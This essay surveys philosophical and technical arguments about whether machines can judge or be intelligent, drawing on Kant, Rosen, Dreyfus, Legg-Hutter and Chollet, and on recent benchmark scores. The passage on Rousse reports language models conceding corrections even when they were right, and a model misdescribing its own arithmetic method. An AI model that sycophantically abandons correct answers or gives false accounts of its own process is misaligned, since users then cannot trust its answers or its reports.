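In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith offers conditions that one can apply to machines. He calls what computers do "reckoning", which covers calculation and skilled data processing. He uses "judgment" to mean deliberate thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action, and that suits the situation.

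An ambulance's map might show a bridge where its camera shows only water. A reckoning system can compare the two and calculate which is more likely to be right. To judge, in Smith's sense, the system must be concerned with the bridge itself and treat both the map and the camera as possibly wrong about it. It must understand that the bridge can't be both standing and washed away, so it has to reject something. It must also care about getting this right, because a patient's life is at stake, and stand by its conclusion. The philosopher John Haugeland, who influenced Smith, said the trouble with computers is that they don't "give a damn".

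Machines can meet some of these conditions. An AI agent that finds a conflict between a program's documentation and its behaviour can run the program to see which is right, and so treats the documentation as fallible. Caring is much harder to establish. An agent may keep checking until the conflict is gone because training rewarded correct answers, but Smith would want to know whether anything matters to the agent itself.

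Smith thinks the AI methods he knew in 2019 were not leading to judgment, but he doesn't rule out that an artefact could someday judge. He also regards judgment as an achievement of human culture that people learn from one another and often fail to exercise. His distinction is therefore between kinds of thinking, and it separates people from machines only as long as no machine meets the conditions for judgment.

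### Hanna's impossibility argument

Robert Hanna makes a much stronger claim. Hanna, in *On the Impossibility of Kantbots*, asks whether a digital computer could be conscious and intelligent and could equal Kant's achievements. He calls the idea "nonsense on stilts" and gives ten reasons. The first two contain the main argument:

1. Intelligence is rational mindedness, which includes consciousness, self-consciousness, perception, thought, caring, free will and the ability to act.
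2. Only living animals can be conscious or self-conscious.
3. A digital computer is a machine, not a living animal.
4. So no digital computer can be intelligent.

The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the second premise. Hanna supports this premise by pointing out that we already know how to produce consciousness, through ordinary human reproduction and development. He infers that consciousness and intelligence are simply the form of a living human body in its surroundings. He compares looking for them in the brain alone to looking for a university in its administration building. But this comparison doesn't show that only animals can have minds. A university is not identical with any one building, yet people can found a new one with different buildings and staff. Nor does knowing one way to produce consciousness show that there is no other.

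Several of the other reasons rest on the claim that people can do things no computer can. Hanna's claim that Kant could go beyond the limits set by Gödel's theorems faces the same objections as Lucas's argument. He also says Kant could handle the halting problem, but nobody has shown that a person could solve it. Another reason is that computers can't improve the quality of what people give them, for example by turning falsehood into truth or meaninglessness into meaning. Yet the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem started from two opposite conjectures, one of which had to be false, and proved the true one.

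The most unusual reason is that a computer can't pretend to be a computer, whereas Kant could, because nothing can pretend to be what it already is. But by the same rule, a computer might pretend to be human and Kant could not, so the rule can't show that people have the greater ability. Hanna adds that pretending requires consciousness and free will, which takes the argument back to the second premise.

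His last reason is that a computer needs a background of meanings and social practices that it can't supply for itself. A child needs such a background too, and gets it from adults. Humans collectively did create their own languages and institutions, so their history differs from that of computers. This would be a difference in capacity only if machines could never extend or change the practices they started with.

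### Attempts to build a Kantian mind

Other philosophers use the same tradition as a guide to building artificial intelligence. An essay in Aeon accepts Kant and Hegel's view that freedom makes people unique, then divides freedom into three capacities that engineers might build. Wisdom is the ability to direct one's other talents, including by redefining a problem. The chess program AlphaZero can beat any human player, but it would never consider winning by bribing the judge. Creativity is the ability to invent rules. Autonomy is the ability to question one's own motives, which the essay explains without assuming a hidden inner self. An autonomous being has many projects and principles, revises them when they conflict, and can always ask who it wants to be.

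The proposal lists abilities to build one by one, but they need not operate separately once built. In the essay, the idea of a self organises all of a person's deliberation, so autonomy would change how the other two capacities operate. The essay's account of current machines is less convincing. It claims that AI can search for answers only after people have done the hard work of setting up the problem, and that true novelty is rare. Developments in mathematics in 2026 have made the second claim outdated, at least in that field. The essay could still hold that no machine has autonomy, by which it means questioning one's own motives.

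The computer scientist Richard Evans has built part of a Kantian mind. In Kim and Schönecker's collection, he describes the Apperception Engine, a program that tries to make sense of readings from sensors. Suppose that a sensor gives the readings dark, light, dark, light. The program looks for a theory of a world that would produce them, as follows:

1. It sorts the readings into classes, such as "dark" and "light".
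2. It writes rules for how things change, such as that whatever is dark now will be light next.
3. It checks the theory against conditions that Evans takes from Kant. For example, a rule must explain every change, and another must state that nothing can be dark and light at once.
4. Other things being equal, it prefers theories that draw finer distinctions. Otherwise it could put every reading into one class and conclude that nothing ever happens.

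Evans stresses that the program writes its own rules and is free to adopt any that meet the conditions, which he thinks is what Kant meant by the spontaneity of the mind. He also used a single system to classify the readings and reason about them, rather than having one system pass its results to another, because reasoning has to influence perception. For example, people can read the same ambiguous shape as an H in "THE" and an A in "CAT" because they know how to spell. In this respect the program fits the transformative view better than the additive one, which suggests that a machine can have at least some of the structure Boyle describes.

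Evans's program combines its readings into one world, but he acknowledges that "no aspect of self-consciousness" is part of it, so nothing in it corresponds to the "I think". He plans to let it sense some of its own activity and construct a theory of that too. On Rousse's account, this would be the wrong kind of self-knowledge. A program that observed its own operations would be like a person who discovers their own prejudice by watching how they behave, but to judge, it would have to settle what to believe by considering the world.

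Baiasu makes a similar objection to the claim that a program of this kind would already be a cognitive agent. He imagines a thermostat that keeps a liquid from boiling. One rule turns on the cooling when the liquid gets too hot, and a second changes the first when the air pressure changes, because liquids boil at lower temperatures under lower pressure. The thermostat has rules and constraints on its rules, but nobody thinks it takes its readings to represent a world. Baiasu concludes that such rules are necessary for experience but not sufficient.

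The comparison leaves out that engineers wrote the thermostat's rules, while Evans's program writes its own. Lee could reply that Evans still chose the conditions the rules must meet. But people didn't choose their basic principles of reasoning either, and Kant thought these were the same for every rational being. In his view, they are our own because we recognise their authority. The dispute is therefore about what it would take for a machine to recognise a principle as binding and not just follow it.

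Kant's writings don't settle whether a machine could do this. Tobias Schlicht, also in Kim and Schönecker's collection, reports that the philosopher Andrew Brook sees Kant as a forerunner of functionalism, the theory that mental states depend on what they do, not what they are made of. Kant did insist that we can't know what the mind is in itself. Another interpreter, Henry Allison, objects that information processing leaves out self-consciousness.

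### Infants, experts and machines that back down

A newborn baby cannot act on its idea of a law or withdraw a claim, so it fails the criterion if these abilities are required from birth. *Antiqua et Nova* avoids this result by basing a person's worth on their nature rather than their current abilities, and it mentions the unborn, the unconscious and the old. Hanna likewise says that healthy humans have an innate capacity for intelligence and use it when they mature.

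If potential counts, we have to say whose potential counts. A network with random weights can also become something that reasons, given enough training. A baby differs because it grows largely by its own processes, but that is a fact about organisms, not about judgment. Babies also pose a problem for the transformative view. When they stare at a floating object, they seem to see that something is odd, long before they can give reasons. On this view, either reason is somehow at work in their seeing from birth, or their perception changes in kind at some point in childhood that nobody has identified.

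Skilled action seems to present the opposite problem, because adults who can reflect often act without reflecting. A driver brakes for a child before she has time to think. Rousse replies that the criterion concerns an ability, which people need not always use. The driver can say afterwards why she braked, and she can reconsider if someone tells her that she braked too hard. Ward, in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, warns against treating such reflection as a separate layer on top of bodily skill, which would be another additive view.

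The driver's explanation may be wrong, however. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among identical pairs of stockings. They mostly picked those on the right, then explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Claude did something similar when it said it had added 36 and 59 by the school method, which it had not used. But giving a reason is different from reporting a cause. If someone asks why you think the truck is closed, the right answer is that its window is shut, whatever happened in your brain. False reports about inner processes therefore don't show that people or models fail to judge.

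The most relevant test for language models is how they respond to criticism. When a user objects, a model may reply that the user is right and that it was mistaken, but Rousse denies that the model has withdrawn a commitment. He says models often accept a correction even when their first answer was right, and that training on human ratings encourages this by rewarding deference. A system that really judged would sometimes defend its answer or ask for evidence. He calls this the difference between "causal updating and normative revision".

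Rousse gives no figures for how often models back down when someone objects, and people back down too. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judging the lengths of lines went along with an obviously wrong majority about a third of the time, and nobody concluded that they were incapable of judgment. Rousse's complaint is therefore strongest if a model gives way however good or bad the objection is. It is weaker if the model gives way too often but more readily to good objections than to bad ones.

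He also points out that a correction usually leaves no trace in a model once the conversation ends. A lasting trace matters for holding a system responsible over time, but requiring one for judgment seems too strict. A patient with severe amnesia may forget a conversation within minutes and still change their mind during it for a good reason.

### What could count as evidence

Rousse lists four things that a self-conscious machine would need: lasting commitments, the ability to notice conflicts between them, an intrinsic drive towards truth, and revision in response to error. Researchers could test for most of these, for example by giving a model equal numbers of sound and unsound objections, all in the same confident tone, and seeing whether it changes its answers only for the sound ones. Success at formal mathematics is not enough, because Lean rejects only steps that fail its rules, and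 a model could do well by always deferring to it. Researchers could also examine whether the system keeps a lasting internal representation of an earlier claim that affects its later answers. This would be easier with Evans's program, whose rules anyone can read, than with a language model.

Behaviour may also be evidence for self-consciousness. Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, argues that if an animal works out new means to its ends, it is probably self-conscious. AI agents also find new means to given ends. But Hegarty's conclusion is about animals, and the inference may be reasonable partly because animals share an evolutionary history with us.

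An intrinsic drive towards truth is the hardest item to test. Even if a model resisted every bad objection, accepted every good one, and kept its commitments for years, Rousse could still ask whether it revised its claims because they were false, which he says involves more than causal updating. But people also change their minds through physical processes in the brain. If revising for a reason consists in the right overall pattern of such processes, a machine might have that pattern, and tests could provide evidence of it. If it is something beyond any pattern, no test could detect it in a machine or in another person.

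Kant accepted the second possibility for moral action. He wrote that experience can never establish with certainty that anyone has acted purely from duty, because they may always have had a hidden selfish motive. He also thought that with enough knowledge of someone's character and circumstances, we could predict their conduct as certainly as an eclipse, and that they would still be free. He reconciled this predictability with freedom by distinguishing people as they appear in nature from people as they are in themselves. On this view, explaining a person's conduct completely by its causes doesn't show that the person is an automaton. Likewise, a complete explanation of a language model by its weights and training would not, by itself, show that the model is an automaton.

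## Living organisms and open-ended situations

By Kant's standard, a bacterium belongs with machines, because it can't act on its own idea of a law. Some biologists instead group bacteria with people and separate both from every computer, because organisms make themselves and computers don't. If they are right, general intelligence depends on something that people share with bacteria and that no present-day program has, however well it reasons.

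### A bacterium and a program

Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher at the University of Vienna, bases this view on three differences between organisms and algorithms. The most basic is that organisms manufacture themselves, a process biologists call autopoiesis. A bacterium's enzymes turn food into proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. The new proteins must fold into the right shape to work, which requires suitable chemical conditions inside the cell. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain those conditions, and the enzymes built both the pumps and the membrane. If any of these processes stops, the others soon stop too. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by drawing in air and melting wax, but it doesn't manufacture itself because it doesn't make the wick it depends on.

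Jaeger thinks self-manufacture gives organisms goals of their own. A bacterium has to keep working to survive, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else wants. When it swims towards sugar, it acts on its own behalf. A chess program also has a goal, but its programmers chose it, and losing does the program no harm. If someone deleted it and reloaded it from a copy a year later, it would play as well as before. Jaeger says people also set the goals of language models, even goals as general as completing text.

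However, an outside origin can't disqualify a goal, since natural selection gave the bacterium its attraction to sugar, much as training gives a model its tendencies. Jaeger's better point is that the bacterium has something at stake, but this is a poor guide to intelligence. Bacteria constantly risk death and can't do algebra, while mathematicians work for years on problems that don't affect their survival. Jaeger needs to show that only something that has to keep itself alive could set itself new goals, and the bacterium example doesn't show this.

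Organisms and computers also differ in how code relates to matter. Engineers separate software from hardware, but in a cell the two depend on each other. A gene is a kind of code in which each group of three DNA letters stands for one of the amino acids that make up proteins. But the enzymes that read genes are themselves products of genes, as if the tape of a Turing machine built the head that reads it. A protein's final shape also depends on conditions in the cell that no gene specifies. A robot can act on the world, but engineers have to supply its cameras and motors, whereas a bacterium grows its own sensors and propellers.

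It is less clear what this has to do with intelligence. A person with a cochlear implant hears through a microphone that engineers supplied, but still understands speech. Jaeger could answer that the rest of the person is self-made, but then his argument rests entirely on self-manufacture, and the separation of software from hardware adds nothing. Jaeger also admits that a program might one day build its own hardware, though he thinks this would require new materials and a new kind of computing, and doubts that it will happen soon. He predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory. His criteria therefore separate living things from today's machines, but not from everything that people could make.

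Jaeger's remaining difference is that algorithms operate in a "small world" and organisms live in a "large" one, terms he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Chess is a small world because its pieces, moves and aim are all explicit, even though it has more possible games than anyone could search. A bacterium in a pond meets countless kinds of molecules, with no labels on the ones that matter. Jaeger calls picking these out the problem of relevance, and argues that algorithms can't generally solve it. To search for the relevant features, a program needs a list of candidates. But drawing up that list requires judging what is relevant, which would require another search with its own list, and so on without end.

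This argument would imply that the bacterium can't act either. Evolution gave it a few kinds of receptor, and it ignores any molecule they don't detect. The receptors can also mislead it. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food. If natural selection can determine what a bacterium responds to, training can do the same for a network, and neither has to begin an endless series of searches.

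Jaeger lists long mathematical proofs among the well-defined tasks at which algorithms outperform people, so the proofs of 2026 are not evidence against his view. A fairer test would use tasks that nobody has fully defined.

### Rosen's circle of causes

Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-manufacture to some extent. Some patterns in simulated grids copy themselves, and some programs rewrite their own rules. But he thinks any such simulation must be incomplete. He relies here on an argument by the mathematical biologist Robert Rosen, who set it out most fully in *Life Itself* (1991).

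Rosen started from a problem about repair. Suppose that an enzyme f turns food A into a product B. Enzymes wear out, so something must make more f. Call it Φ. But Φ wears out too, so something must make more Φ, and then something must make more of that. Rosen ended this regress by letting B make Φ. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) gives the resulting equations, which come to this:

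| Change | What brings it about | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| A becomes B | f | B = f(A) |
| B becomes f | Φ | f = Φ(B) |
| f becomes Φ | B | Φ = B(f) |

Aristotle called the bronze of a statue its material cause and the sculptor its efficient cause. In Rosen's scheme, the material A comes from outside, but the organism makes every efficient cause itself. He therefore called organisms "closed to efficient causation". A car factory isn't closed in this way, because its robots make cars and other factories make the robots.

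Rosen believed that all organisms have this closure, that nothing else does, and that no Turing machine can simulate it. The difficulty is that the definitions are circular. We need Φ to say what f is, and B to say what Φ is, but B comes from f. A program needs its instructions before it starts, but here there seems to be no instruction that one could write first. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends a strong form of the claim, in which closure is all or nothing and adding more mechanical parts to a machine will never produce it. According to the paper, a mechanism can completely describe any single part of an organism, but not the whole.

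*An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) finds a gap in the part of Rosen's argument that precedes any discussion of computers. Rosen suggested that the last step, in which B makes Φ, follows from the structure of the rest. The paper argues that it doesn't, and proposes treating it as an assumption about living things. Biologists would then have to determine whether real cells satisfy it.

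### Can a computer close the circle?

Circular definitions can be harmless. The equation x = 6 − x defines x in terms of itself, and its solution is 3. Rosen's equations look harder because each letter except A stands for both a thing and a process, but three very short programs satisfy them:

- B takes any program and returns a new program that always outputs the one B was given.
- f always outputs B, whatever its input.
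- Φ always outputs f, whatever its input.

If f receives A, it outputs B. If B receives f, it returns Φ, a program that always outputs f. If Φ receives B, it outputs f. All three equations hold, and every step finishes immediately. A programmer can write B first without mentioning the others, then f, then Φ.

In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart published a solution in the λ-calculus, the notation that Church used to define computable functions. A function in this notation can take other functions, or even itself, as input. According to *Rosen’s (M,R) system in process algebra* (Gatherer and Galpin, 2013), María Luz Cárdenas and colleagues objected that the solution ignores the difference between everything a metabolism produces and the small part that acts as a catalyst. They also said that Rosen required a computation to finish after finitely many steps.

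The point about finishing is weak. *Closing the Loop* (2024) quotes Rosen's definition, which requires the machine to halt for any input "in the domain of f", meaning any input for which the function has a value. The three short programs meet this standard requirement. The complaint about catalysts is stronger, since satisfying the equations is plainly not enough for life. The program f only returns a B that a programmer wrote, rather than building it out of A.

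Gatherer and Galpin simulated Rosen's scheme as a set of chemical reactions. They kept the supply of A at 1,000 molecules while f, B and Φ made one another and at least some of them gradually broke down. With one choice of reaction rates, the system settled at about 286 molecules of f, 495 of B and 577 of Φ. With another, the equations for average behaviour predicted a steady state, but in one random run the system "died" when all the reactions stopped halfway through.

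A. H. Louie, a former student of Rosen's, had rejected an earlier model of this kind as a mere simulation. In his view, such a program may imitate an organism's behaviour without reproducing the pattern of causes behind it. Louie has a point, because the simulated cell didn't make the processor that carries out every step of the simulation. Gatherer and Galpin don't claim to have refuted Rosen, but *Integral Biomathics* describes other critics' argument that his central proof is wrong because the machines he contrasted with organisms aren't a realistic model of artificial life.

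Louie's reply also changes the question. A simulated bacterium isn't alive, but that doesn't show there is something the simulation can't compute. The halting problem is a definite question that no program can answer for every input. Rosen's followers would need a comparable question that organisms can answer and computers can't.

Their best candidate may be protein folding. *Naturalizing relevance realization* describes a later version of Rosen's scheme in which the interior of the cell, where proteins fold, is itself an efficient cause that belongs to the whole cell rather than to any single part. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, say that Rosen treated folding as a prime example of closure, and infer that a folded protein's shape is essentially non-algorithmic. But the program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of a great many proteins from their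 amino acids, even though it relies partly on patterns in known structures and so doesn't reproduce what happens in a cell.

Rubin and colleagues use "non-computable" to mean that no algorithm can fully describe how an organism produces the conditions for its own existence, not that organisms are impossible to simulate. Closure in this sense may well separate living things from computers, but it doesn't limit the problems a computer can solve. It also doesn't separate human intelligence from other forms of life, since mould has closure too.

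### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, accept that brains obey the laws of physics but deny that anyone can use those laws to predict what a brain will do. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. In outline, they argue:

1. Artificial general intelligence would need to be at least comparable to human intelligence.
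2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

In Landgrebe and Smith's sense, a complex system, such as turbulent water, runs on a flow of energy, its behaviour depends on its surroundings, and tiny differences in it can grow into large ones. Such a system may also change so much that its past is not a fair sample of its future, so statistics can't replace the missing model. Landgrebe and Smith compare artificial general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine and say that nobody will ever engineer even the general intelligence of a crow.

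The second step is doubtful. A calculator multiplies without a model of anyone's brain, and engineers built chess programs without modelling a grandmaster. Landgrebe and Smith agree that this works for narrow tasks, but they reject other routes to general intelligence. Language models are hard to fit into their argument, because developers can't predict in detail what a trained model will be able to do, and they don't need to in order to build it. Evolution also produced crows without a mathematical model of a crow. Landgrebe and Smith answer that people can't engineer a process like evolution, because there is no adequate model of evolution either. But this answer again assumes that people can build only what they can predict.

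The third step is mistaken because producing something that behaves like a particular system doesn't require predicting that system. A weather program can't predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next spring, because small errors in its starting data grow too quickly. But it can simulate a spring that looks realistic to a meteorologist. Likewise, an artificial mind would only have to respond as well as a person could, not predict what any actual person will say next.

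William Rapaport, who argued that relations between symbols are enough for meaning, objected that an approximate emulation might be good enough. Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never demanded a perfect one. In their view, mathematics can't model even a parrot that masters a new situation at the first attempt. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that a system must contain a model of the parrot to perform as well as the parrot does.

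Landgrebe and Smith devoted a chapter to why machines will not master human language, so their argument can be tested on conversation. They argue that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the universe, so nobody could collect enough of them to train a machine. A similar calculation shows that nobody could build Block's lookup table, but it doesn't rule out a model that generalises from the conversations it has seen. Their book came out in August 2022, and within three years GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test. Five minutes of small talk doesn't show mastery of a language, but a machine that needed an example of every conversation could not have managed it.

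Even if the argument worked, it would not set people apart from animals, because all organisms are complex systems by the definition it uses, as are turbulent rivers. Landgrebe and Smith's claim is about what engineers can build, and it covers every future machine as well as today's.

### Problems and situations

Landgrebe and Smith think that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was right about AI fifty years earlier but lacked the mathematics to prove it. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus criticised the AI of the time, which represented the world as a collection of facts and applied logical rules to them. One of his examples was betting on a horse race. A gambler usually considers the horse's age, its past results and the jockey, but on some days the horse's allergy or the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner matters more. Nobody could list every such fact in advance, and a longer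 list would make it harder to find the one that matters today. Dreyfus thought that people notice what is important because they are already involved in the situation, not because they search a list.

The mathematician and philosopher Daniel Andler came to AI through Dreyfus, whose seminar he attended at Berkeley in the early 1970s. In an interview with Florian Forestier for the *Revue Politique et Parlementaire*, Andler recalls learning in the seminar that showing a machine can't think is much harder than he had imagined. He later helped translate Dreyfus's book into French, and he has tried to sharpen its distinction between problems and situations.

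Boisseau (2024) reviews Andler's 2023 book in *Daniel Andler, Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine* and reports how Andler defines problems and situations. A problem is unambiguous, and a satisfactory answer solves it. A situation is something singular and concrete that someone lives through. Andler accepts that machines can solve problems but holds that it is conceptually impossible for them to face situations.

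In Renaissance Numérique's *Artificial intelligence and human intelligence, with Daniel Andler* (2024), Andler gives the example of deciding whether to invite an elderly aunt to a family party. If the host decides to seat as many relatives as possible on twelve chairs while keeping apart any two who quarrel, that is a problem a program can solve. But the host first had to decide to consider chairs and quarrels rather than the aunt's loneliness or what she once did for the family. Some decisions about the aunt are better than others, but no test can establish which is correct. He compares this to ethics and aesthetics, where people can always reopen the discussion.

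AI researchers may ask Andler which features of a situation are relevant so that they can model it. He told Forestier that by asking, they concede his point, because anyone who can supply the list has already done the part that takes intelligence. He therefore divides common sense into two parts. A machine might acquire the first, the huge collection of facts that people pick up in childhood, but not the second, the sense of what a situation calls for. In Bacaro's *Intervista a Daniel Andler*, he describes human intelligence as essentially the faculty that evolution gave us for dealing with situations.

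This criticism is strong against programs that depend on people to list the relevant features, as the programs Dreyfus attacked did, but weaker against systems that learn. Nobody tells a language model which details of a long email matter, yet it can often pick them out. Andler could reply that it learned this from people who had already sorted the important from the unimportant in what they wrote. But people also learn from others what matters at a funeral or in a job interview.

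Andler also argues from experience that every substitute eventually fails in some case its designers didn't foresee, and concludes that no AI system will literally possess human intelligence. All substitutes so far may have failed in this way, but a system can fail where a person would succeed and still do better overall, as Andler allows.

He is also inconsistent about who can be in a situation. In the Renaissance Numérique interview, he defines a situation as something that happens to a conscious human being. His definition of intelligence, as quoted in Polytechnique Insights, covers human and non-human animals. He told Forestier that all biological beings are familiar with situations, which would include bacteria. His distinction could therefore set apart only humans, all animals or all living things, depending on how much awareness a situation requires.

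### Agents with loose instructions

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test of whether AI agents can do work that nobody has fully specified. The test uses real projects that freelance professionals had completed for pay. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and people judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index first appeared. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

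A client's brief is often not yet a problem in Andler's sense. Suppose a client wants a short film about a new kettle. Someone has to decide what to show and when the film is good enough, and reasonable judges may disagree about the result. An agent that does as well as a professional on two projects in five is probably doing some of the work of turning situations into problems. The rise from 2.5% in about a year also suggests a difference in degree, not in kind.

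Andler could answer that the client had already done the hardest part by noticing that the kettle wasn't selling and deciding that a film might help. But the human freelancer starts from the same brief, and we don't call the freelancer's work unintelligent because someone else chose the goal. The agents' failures would support Andler only where an agent misjudged what the client wanted. The overall score doesn't separate those failures from cases where the agent understood the brief but produced a video that won't play.

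In *IA, quo vadis ?*, Andler and Khamassi (2025) accept that robots that learn, which Khamassi works on, can set some goals for themselves, but they think these robots still can't choose their final goal. A robot that has to become unbeatable at chess might decide to recharge its battery and practise handling the pieces before it plays. But it can't decide that it would rather watch today, because people set its final goal.

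Robots can benefit from some freedom in how they pursue a goal. Suppose a robot has to leave a maze whose exit lies to the north, but the only route first goes a long way south. If the designer rewards robots for getting closer to the exit, the ones that head south will score badly at first. Adding a reward for trying new routes lets some of them find the way out. These robots find a path the designer didn't know, but the designer still chose the goal and decided to encourage exploration as a way to reach it.

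Andler and Khamassi distinguish solving a problem from finding a new one worth solving, as scientists and artists do. They would like a benchmark for this ability but aren't sure how to build one. A program that generated questions at random would produce far too many worthless ones. Mathematics might be the easiest place to start. Researchers could mix conjectures from models and people, then ask mathematicians which ones they would want to work on, without telling them the source of each.

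If the models did well, they would have shown that they can both find and solve problems. Andler could still deny that they had faced a situation, because nothing was at stake for them. His criterion would then be close to Jaeger's. It would separate living things from machines by definition, so no benchmark result could count against it. If facing a situation instead means working out what matters in it, AI agents can already do this to some extent, and the criterion excludes only the machines that can't.

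## Measuring humans and machines on one scale

Andler and Jaeger look for something that people have and machines lack. Other researchers define intelligence just as formally, but as a quantity that any system can have more or less of. On such a scale, people and machines can differ only in degree.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Müller's standard definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, turned it into a formula:

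Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action in the light of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ.
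- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit halves the weight of the environment.
- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence.

Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter think intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next.

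As a toy example, suppose there are only three environments. In the first, the same button always gives a reward. In the second, the rewarded button alternates between left and right. The third is chess against a strong opponent. Suppose the programs for these environments are 2, 3 and 6 bits long, though real ones would be much longer. The two agents are a chess program and a simple learner that tracks which actions have been rewarded.

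| Environment | Weight | Chess program's expected reward | Simple learner's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same button pays | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Paying button alternates | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 1/64 | 1 | 0 |

Υ(chess program) = 0.1/4 + 0.1/8 + 1/64 ≈ 0.053

Υ(simple learner) = 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0 = 0.325

The learner comes out about six times as intelligent. Legg and Hutter likewise expect a very low score for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it could only play chess.

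Nobody can calculate the real measure, because finding K(μ) would require ruling out every shorter program, and that would require solving the halting problem. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a complexity measure that also counts a program's running time, which would make the weights computable.

The length of a program also depends on the universal machine that runs it, which is roughly the language it is written in. Suppose a different machine has chess built in, so that chess takes 1 bit and the button games take 6 and 7. The weights become 1/2 for chess and 1/64 and 1/128 for the button games. The chess program now scores about 0.502 and the learner about 0.020, so their order has reversed. A program that translates between two machines has a fixed length, which limits how far the weights can change, but a 100-bit translator allows a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

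In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of machine can make even AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the original measure, perform very badly. They concluded that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective". Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

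The measure scores only behaviour. Legg and Hutter leave the agent's inner workings undefined and count this as an advantage, since the same test then applies to an animal, a person or a program. Because the rewards come from the environment, the test measures instrumental intelligence, and an agent gets no credit for choosing its own goals.

### Skill and the ability that produced it

An agent can score well on Legg and Hutter's measure because its designers built in the right knowledge. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objects to measures of this sort in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill alone doesn't measure intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or training data.

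Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that could also have been used to learn many other things. A chess program's skill doesn't support the same inference, because engineers may have built it for chess alone. In that case, the program is a product of their intelligence rather than intelligent itself. Chollet uses this difference to answer the complaint that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine succeeds. In his view, skill at one task never demonstrated intelligence in a machine, unless the task was to acquire new skills across a broad range.

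He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. For a single task, the core of his formula is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it picks up while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that goes beyond the simplest rule that fits the training examples. Suppose two systems become equally good at a new game whose generalisation difficulty is 0.6. Both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other needs 0.9. The first scores 0.6/0.3 = 2 and the second scores 0.6/1.0 = 0.6. The full measure averages such scores over many tasks and ways of training. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly either.

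Chen and colleagues consider two chess masters of the same strength equals, however long each took to learn. But by Chollet's measure, the faster learner is more intelligent if both had the same priors and the slower one needed more experience. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this efficiency, though it accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. The doubt seems reasonable, since a retired judge who has become slow to learn may still reason brilliantly about law.

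### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, that tries to control for priors and experience instead of measuring them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by reflecting it, and the test-taker must apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles assume only what Chollet considers close to innate in people, such as the idea of an object and basic geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are secret.

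According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 kept the first version's grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has a handful of actions, and must find out what they do and what counts as winning.

| Version | People | Early AI score | High AI score in 2026 |
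|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 30 seconds per puzzle | About 20% (2020) | Over 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | About 300 seconds per puzzle | 24% (2025) | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Able to solve every game | Below 1% (March 2026) | 100% with retained reasoning, 81.2% without |

The claim that people can solve every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle applies to people as a group. About a quarter of the individuals who try a typical puzzle fail to solve it.

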